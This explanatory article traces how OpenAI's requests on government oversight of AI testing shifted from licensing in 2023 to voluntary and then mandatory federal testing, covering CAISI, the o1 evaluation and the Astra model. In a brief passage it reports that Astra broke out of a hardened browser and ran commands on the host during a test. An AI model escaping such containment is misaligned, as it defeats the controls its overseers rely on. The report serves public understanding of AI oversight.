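# How OpenAI's position on government oversight of AI testing changed, 2023 to 2025

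## Background: forms of oversight and the bodies involved

In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. By 2025 the company was asking for voluntary federal testing and relief from state AI laws, and it wanted California to accept its federal testing agreement as compliance with the state's rules. In 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. The size of this change depends on how a test differs from a license and on who may act when a model does badly on a test.

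All of these requests concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far.

### What a safety test measures

Developers test frontier models for many things, including how reliably they refuse harmful requests. The argument about government oversight is mostly about dangerous-capability evaluations: tests of whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Because the aim is to learn what the model can do at all, evaluators often want it without its protections. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand federal testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.)

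One common method measures "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave novices a series of laboratory tasks from viral reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from cloned genetic material. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet. The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

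Taken at face value, the models did not help. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. There was also a sign of help at one step. Among participants who stuck with the whole study, 51 of 64 with language models succeeded at cell culture, against 40 of 64 without. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using the internet alone, and it was too small to give statistically significant results. Official guidance on how to run such studies is still at the draft stage: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) went out for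 public comment in November 2026. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

A biological test may well not give a clear pass or fail, so somebody has to decide how much uplift is too much. Cybersecurity results can be more clear-cut. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

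OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards, and Campus Technology reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI then released Astra. The company itself had written the threshold, judged the results against it and decided what protection was enough.

### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

Under voluntary access, a company agrees to let a government body test its model, usually before release, but the company makes all the decisions that follow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body inside NIST, works on this basis. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. After a bad result, CAISI can tell the company and the rest of the government what it found,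 but it cannot order a change. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". A company may also decline to take part, or stop participating.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, discussed that last weakness in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper covers a June 2026 executive order in which President Trump asked developers to give the government 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. The analysts warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short to find the risks. They also mentioned, as a separate approach, that the administration had required OpenAI's rival Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills. A government that tests models only with developers' consent may therefore still have other ways to intervene, but they don't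 come from the testing agreement.

A duty to report results requires the developer to tell the government what its tests found. The developer still decides whether to release the model, and a bad result has no automatic consequence. Officials who learn of a danger this way can try to persuade the company, warn others or look for some other legal power. The company cannot withdraw from the duty while it is in force, and can only try to get the rule changed.

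Under a reporting requirement, a company cannot report a danger it never tested for. Mandatory evaluation addresses this by legally requiring the developer to let a government tester, or one the government names, examine the model. The tester chooses what to look for and how to interpret the results. The developer cannot lawfully refuse the test, but if the tester has no veto, it may still release the model knowing that a bad result is on record. The Congressional Research Service cites the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. In July 2026, the Service still described federal testing requirements as something Congress might consider.

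In a required independent audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the government checks the developer's safety claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes and kept to its own thresholds. The company may be able to change auditors, but it must have one. The argument for ranking audits above mandatory evaluation is that they cover more than the testing of a single model. That ranking is debatable, because a government tester may well be stricter than an auditor the company picks and pays. Depending on the law that requires the audit, a bad result might be published, reported to a regulator or punished with a fine.

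Under licensing, a developer may not build or release certain models without a government permit, which the agency can refuse or later withdraw. A bad test result can keep a model off the market, and a company that dislikes the permit's terms cannot lawfully proceed without accepting them. Of all these arrangements, only licensing by its nature gives the government the final decision on release. A company can therefore consistently favor compulsory testing and oppose licensing, and switching from requesting one to requesting the other can be a large change even if both requests mention "testing".

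### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, created a federal reporting duty that lasted a little under fifteen months. Biden had no new act of Congress to rely on, so the order based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, published a paper criticizing that use of the law.

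The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

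Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

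Developers had to give the government three sorts of information:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and how they guarded them
- the model's results in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

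The last item, on test results, did not explicitly require companies to run tests. NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing, and companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. This can be read as an implied duty to run those tests. Before the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not allow the Commerce Department to delay or forbid a release.

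President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, through Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. CIO Dive later reported that Trump had called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. When OpenAI sent its proposals to the new administration that March, it no longer needed to argue against the requirement, but whether anything should replace it was still an open question.

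### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST is a measurement and standards agency, and much of its work on AI is voluntary guidance for companies. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there in 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement giving the institute access to its major new models before and after release; a timeline by the EA Crux Project dates it to August 29.

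On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This overstated the old institute's power, since it too had tested models by agreement. CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to rely on voluntary agreements, but its tasks changed. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It also became the industry's main government contact for testing.

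OpenAI's agreement remained in place after the change. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

CAISI is in a weak position for a body on which so much of the federal approach depends. Congress has considered establishing such a center in statute, most recently in a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026). An Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI had urged policymakers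 to give the center more money and support. The center has been renamed again, to CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", but it was called CAISI for most of the period at issue.

### OSTP and federal preemption

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates the president's science and technology policy. It does not license or test AI models, but it led the work on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. The plan drew more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). OpenAI's comment is one of the main records of what the company wanted that year.

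OpenAI's requests included federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire field. A federal agency can sometimes override state rules by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. A president cannot cancel a state AI law by executive order.

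The Action Plan shows that an administration can pressure states over their AI laws without a new statute, though the plan left those laws in force. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's existing powers under a 1934 act. The White House said in the same passage that it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

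Deemed compliance can give a company some of the same relief. A state treats the company as meeting its rules because the company has joined another scheme, such as a federal testing agreement. The state can grant this itself, so Congress need not act. If the other scheme is voluntary, the effect of deemed compliance depends heavily on what the company must do to stay in it.

### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

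Federal policy moved back toward testing in 2026 but kept it voluntary. CIO Dive called the June order a "striking about-face". In August the White House said it had finalized a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). A voluntary safety accord with the industry followed in September. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the executives who met Trump that day (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

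| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency |
| July 21, 2023 | OpenAI and six other companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty |
| August 29, 2024 | OpenAI signs a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute |
| September 29, 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety |
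| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| March 13, 2025 | OpenAI sends OSTP its proposals for the AI Action Plan |
| June 3, 2025 | Lutnick announces the change from the institute to CAISI |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| August 2025 | OpenAI asks California's governor for deemed compliance |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a later frontier AI safety bill |
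| May 5, 2026 | NIST announces new CAISI testing agreements and the renegotiation of earlier ones |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review before release |
| August 3, 2026 | The White House says its voluntary testing framework is final |
| September 29, 2026 | The White House announces its voluntary accord with AI companies |

Some of these events are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than others. Testimony or a policy submission shows what the company asks for in front of a particular audience, and the company risks little if nothing comes of it. A signature shows what the company will accept, although an agreement it can leave commits it to less than a law would. Its conduct on a state bill is stronger evidence, because by then a rule is close to binding and the company has to support it, fight it or stay quiet. But a company that wants some form of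 oversight may still oppose a bill over its details, or because it would rather have one federal rule than many state ones.

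## What OpenAI asked the federal government for

### The license proposal of 2023

OpenAI made the case for licensing to the federal government four times between mid-May and late June 2023, much more strongly at some times than at others. Altman made the strongest case in spoken testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He wanted safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He also wanted outside experts, independent of both the company and the agency, to audit whether models met the standards.

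His written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was milder and did not ask for a new agency. He called it "vital" that companies meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider" combining "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold with incentives to comply. Registration, unlike licensing, only requires a developer to tell the government about a model. OpenAI could therefore fairly have said that Congress had taken its advice even if Congress had passed a registration law that gave the government no power to block a model.

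OpenAI gave its fullest account on June 12 in *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI suggested that developers might need a license to create the most capable models, which would give the government a say before training began. License holders might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt up-to-date security and safeguards. OpenAI also raised the idea of licensing the companies that supply computing power, as a "powerful complementary tool for enforcement", and pointed out that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

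OpenAI was more hesitant about audits than Altman had been in May. It wrote that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable", but that it was unclear how to select assessors with the right expertise and incentives, or what standards they should apply.

Ten days later, Altman (2023) sent senators written answers, *Questions for the Record*, that repeated much of the NTIA comment. He supported licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", meaning those likely to be more capable than models with an established safety record. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would therefore probably not have needed a license. Altman also wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out.

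Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman did not supply one. He said OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category, and at other times used "more holistic and qualitative criteria", such as whether its understanding of the risks had settled. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI therefore did not yet consistently use the kind of pass-or-fail tests that Altman had recommended to the Senate in May.

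Altman's answers already contained two themes of OpenAI's later position, though both meant something different by 2025. He strongly supported efforts to "harmonize" expectations for AI developers, and listed NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, talks between the United States and the European Union, and other global initiatives. He did not ask Congress to override state law. He also saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing before deployment, which could fill the gap "even before new laws are fully implemented".

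Biden's executive order of that October required reporting but not a license. OpenAI had suggested something similar in June, when it told the NTIA that the government might consider disclosure and registration for training runs expected to produce highly capable models. It said this would help policymakers "get ahead of trends", provided they kept the information secure. The comment predates the order, so it shows support for the idea of reporting but not necessarily for the order's specific terms.

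### The March 2025 proposals

Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's proposals for the AI Action Plan to OSTP on March 13, 2025. The proposals covered regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. The section on regulation, headed "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", is little more than a page long and contains no proposal for licensing, mandatory testing or mandatory reporting.

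Lehane proposed an exchange in which AI companies would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run the program, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and would give companies a single "front door" to the national security agencies. Officials would learn about the risks and abilities of new models, partly through testing facilities on secure federal premises. They would also check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models.

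In return, companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and strong protection for any information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such regulation, although the governor had vetoed it the previous September. In a footnote he acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress.

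The plan would exempt "participating companies" from state rules on frontier safety, so a developer could gain the exemption by joining a program that it was free to leave. Lehane did not specify how much testing a company would have to accept to participate, or whether it would lose the exemption by keeping its most worrying model out of the tests. What the public would get in return depends almost entirely on those terms. If they had been strict, the program could have worked much like a mandatory test for any company that wanted the exemption.

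Lehane's reason was a "patchwork" of state rules, and he cited "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. That count overstates the problem his proposal addressed, because it includes AI bills of every kind, even those with no prospect of passing, while the preemption he described was for rules on frontier model security.

The request for liability protection was also a change. The 2025 proposals warned only about too much liability. In June 2023, Altman had told Senator Dick Durbin that liability rules should divide responsibility among AI developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users. He said that rules that were too strict could lead companies to restrict useful services, but also that a company might benefit from weak oversight "at the expense of the overall good of society" if the rules were too lax.

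### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Two months later Altman returned to the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. In his 2023 written statement he had called regulation of AI "essential". In his prepared statement for 2025 he wrote mainly about the benefits of AI and the need for data centers, chips and energy, and did not ask for safety rules.

The Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), records the best-known exchange. Cruz first criticized SB 1047, which he said would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". He then asked how harmful it would be to the race for AI if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

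Altman was therefore calling prior approval disastrous, not all regulation or testing, and Cruz had described prior approval in terms that few witnesses would defend. Still, a license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman had recommended one to the Senate two years earlier. He did not distinguish a narrow license for the most capable models from the heavy-handed system that Cruz presented as European. Instead he talked about limits on training data, obstacles to building infrastructure and the danger of setting standards too early. He added that he would be "totally fine" with a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked out what they should be.

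Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but lawmakers could easily overdo it. He also gave what may be his most direct account of how his mind had changed: "as I have learned more about how the world works I am more afraid" of policy going too far, with "really bad consequences".

Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman consistently preferred fewer obligations. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. The other three said yes, and Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be "quite bad" but one "light touch" federal framework would be fine. At the end, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state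 AI regulation, or some form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, Altman's written answers afterward described OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute as "a good model" for voluntary partnership. Schatz asked in writing whether the company still maintained its voluntary commitments from the Biden years. Altman replied that OpenAI continued to prioritize safe, secure and transparent development, but did not say whether it still maintained the commitments. He did say clearly that OpenAI remained committed to separate pledges made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

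### Explaining the change

OpenAI's main stated reason was competition with China. Lehane wrote that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so any burden on American developers helped their Chinese rivals. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Altman sounded calmer in May, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal", though he also thought American models were not ahead by much.

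Delay was another reason. Altman was asked what had gone wrong in Europe, and he said OpenAI often had to leave the EU out when it launched new features and models because "they have this long process before a model can go out". He said users there could end up months behind even when a model was safe.

The patchwork argument is a good argument for a single national rule, but a federal license would be such a rule, so it cannot explain why OpenAI stopped asking for one. The arguments about delay and China can explain it, because a license takes time to obtain and an American agency has little power over a model that a Chinese company develops at home. But both problems were foreseeable in 2023, when OpenAI compared AI with drug manufacturing, an industry in which approval is notoriously slow. Altman also recognized then that other countries mattered, and asked policymakers to consider how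 to apply licensing globally.

A skeptic would conclude from the timing that OpenAI favored regulation while it was hypothetical and adjusted its requests to suit whoever was in office. In 2023 the White House was sympathetic to AI regulation, and a licensing law was a distant prospect, so OpenAI risked little by supporting one. By March 2025 the states were writing bills that might bind the company, and the new administration had revoked Biden's order. Lehane opened OpenAI's submission by quoting President Trump and later quoted Vice President Vance.

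The timing lends some support to the skeptic's account, but it also fits a sincere change of mind. A company may learn what it dislikes about regulation only when it sees a real bill, and the 2023 documents were already heavily hedged. The skeptic's account is strongest in explaining why OpenAI took no middle position in March 2025. A company worried only about delay and inconsistent state laws could have asked for one mandatory federal test with a short deadline. OpenAI did not ask for a mandatory federal test until 2026.

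### From voluntary tests to mandatory ones in 2026

In early June 2026, two days after Trump's order on voluntary review, Altman was in Washington urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a public launch, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026). They said he also wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. This was consistent with his position the year before, but with more emphasis on making the testers competent.

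OpenAI went further in a policy blueprint the same month, proposing that CAISI evaluation be mandatory for frontier models. The blueprint kept OpenAI's opposition to release approvals, giving CAISI no power to block a release, and its March 2025 proposal that federal law preempt state rules on frontier safety. Mandatory testing was a substantial concession from a company that had insisted on "purely voluntary and optional" cooperation fifteen months earlier.

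On September 9 OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Under these rules, a developer's duties would depend on what its model could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. A legal requirement to pass such a gate before release would be close to the license OpenAI asked for in 2023. In OpenAI's own September post, however, the "alignment-evaluation gate" is a check that the company applies to its own models to see whether they behave as intended, so the post is not evidence that OpenAI had gone back to asking for release approvals.

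That month OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require AI companies to submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Altman had asked for independent audits in May 2023, but a month later OpenAI was unsure about them. By September 2026, the company again supported two parts of his original plan, required testing and outside checks, but without the licensing agency that would have acted on the results.

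In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules while the White House still preferred voluntary agreements, which does not fit well with the idea that the company simply told each administration what it wanted to hear. Self-interest could still have played a part. California's SB 53 was already law, so OpenAI was no longer choosing between federal rules and no rules. A national law that displaced state laws might well suit it better than having to follow the state laws.

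On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is somewhat like a license, because a company could not simply go ahead after a bad result. But Altman and Brockman proposed it as an agreement among AI labs, whereas a license is something a government can refuse to grant.

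### One dangerous model under three proposals

Suppose a developer tests a new model without its safeguards and finds that it would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The developer believes its safeguards will stop such people from getting that help and wants to release the model next month.

Under the plan that Altman described to the Senate in May 2023, a federal agency could refuse to license a model that failed a required test. The developer could strengthen its safeguards and apply again, and independent auditors would check whether the model now met the standard. If a danger came to light only after release, the agency could withdraw the license. Altman's written testimony, however, left open the possibility that Congress would require only registration. In that case, the government would have known that the model existed but could have done little more.

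Under the March 2025 proposals, the government might never learn of the result, because a developer outside the voluntary program would have no federal duty to report it. If the developer took part and let federal scientists examine the model, they could confirm the danger, share classified intelligence about groups seeking such weapons and suggest better safeguards. The developer could still release the model on schedule. State officials might otherwise have had grounds to act under a state law on frontier safety, but a participating company would be exempt from it.

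Under the June 2026 blueprint, the developer could not avoid the test. CAISI would have to evaluate the model, so federal officials would know how dangerous it was. They could press the developer to wait or try to act under some other law, but the testing law itself would not let them stop the release. Preemption would keep states from stopping it with their own frontier-safety rules. If officials found no other power to use and the developer still thought its safeguards were good enough, it would release the model next month as planned.

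## What OpenAI signed, and what testing followed

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, OpenAI and six other companies made eight promises to the White House, which needed no act of Congress and carried no penalty. The first, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for every major public release that the commitments covered. The companies would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and bias. The promise did not set a standard that models had to pass on self-copying, although Altman had recommended one in May.

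The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for external testing. The text did not require these experts to come from the government, and it did not bar the companies from choosing them. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all seven had agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, though they could withhold results about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

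The testing and reporting promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House listed GPT-4 among the models that made up that frontier. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments therefore did not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023). The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier as of July 2023, the promises cover almost every flagship model since. If the frontier moves with each release, they don't cover a model that only matches the strongest rival.

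The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Bruce Reed, the White House official in charge of AI policy, told reporters the commitments were "a bridge to where we need to go", and OpenAI presented them as a contribution to the debate over new laws. Congress has not passed such a law, so the commitments should still apply, unless state laws count as "regulations", which the wording does not rule out. But the White House named nobody to check compliance, and Altman did not say in 2025 whether OpenAI still followed them.

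### The testing agreement of August 2024

OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute gave government scientists a role in testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive OpenAI's major new models before and after their public release. The two would also research together how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Anthropic signed a memorandum too.

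NIST summarized the memorandum in its announcement but did not reproduce it. The summary mentions no power to delay a release and no duty to publish results, and it does not define a "major" model or say how long the testers would have. The full text may cover some of these points, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the memorandum was not legally binding, so a power to delay a release would have had little force.

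Altman wrote on X that day that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson took this as an indirect criticism of SB 1047, which California's legislature had just passed and which, unlike the memorandum, included penalties. OpenAI later used the agreement to argue, in both Washington and California, for relief from state rules.

### The o1 evaluation of December 2024

The best-documented test under the agreement is the joint American and British evaluation of o1, a model OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. Before the release, staff from both institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings. The findings became public on December 18, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

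The institutes tested o1 on cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with four models already available, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. For many tests, they ran o1 as an agent, giving it software tools and letting it work through a task step by step in a sealed-off computer environment. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

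| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. "Apprentice" meant someone with one to three years of professional experience. The machine-learning score is an average, where 100% is the largest improvement humans had made to the model in question.

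o1 outperformed the comparison models only on the American cyber challenges, where it solved 18 of 40 (45%) and the best of the others solved 14 (35%). Each percentage has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the lead alone is weak evidence that o1 was more capable. Still, o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. It solved none of the challenges that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

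The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did about as well as the best comparison models, and better when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The British institute also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had tested an early version that did not yet have all of its final safeguards and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults, but they thought a version better suited to tools might score higher. UK AISI said it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Most of UK AISI's tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and only two called for an expert.

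The evaluation shows that voluntary access can work. OpenAI provided an unreleased model, and two governments examined it and reported back in time for the company to act. But o1 mostly performed like models already on sale, so the evaluation didn't show how OpenAI would respond to an alarming result. The company applied its own release rule, stated at the top of its report on o1, that it could deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place (OpenAI, 2024). A worrying government finding could have stopped the release if it had led OpenAI to rate o1 above "medium".

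### Security testing in 2025

By 2025 the testers were also looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's products and safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

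The British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, spent months testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions without certain protections, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the company's safety monitors. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to change its products or retrain its filters. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

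These results are better evidence that voluntary access works than the o1 scores are, because the testers found faults and OpenAI fixed them. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix these faults and could do so without withdrawing a product. The arrangement would have faced a much harder test if the testers had found a model too dangerous to sell.

The published account also came mainly from the company being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a three-paragraph statement that confirms the work and refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. For o1, by contrast, the government testers had published their methods and scores themselves.

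### The 2026 review order and Astra

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 added a second route for voluntary testing, run largely by the security agencies and focused on cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order's request for up to 30 days of early access applies only to those models.

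The order allows a maximum of 30 days and sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory license or permit, which Altman had requested in 2023.

OpenAI took part with Astra, the model that reached the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, called it a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." Axios did not report what the reviewers found, how long they had or whether they asked for changes. The framework itself is also unpublished, so outsiders know much less about this review than about the test of o1, a far less capable model.

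OpenAI restricted Astra before releasing it. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get those capabilities. A government reviewer might well ask for such a restriction, but OpenAI may have imposed it anyway, because its own framework already called for stronger safeguards at the Critical level.

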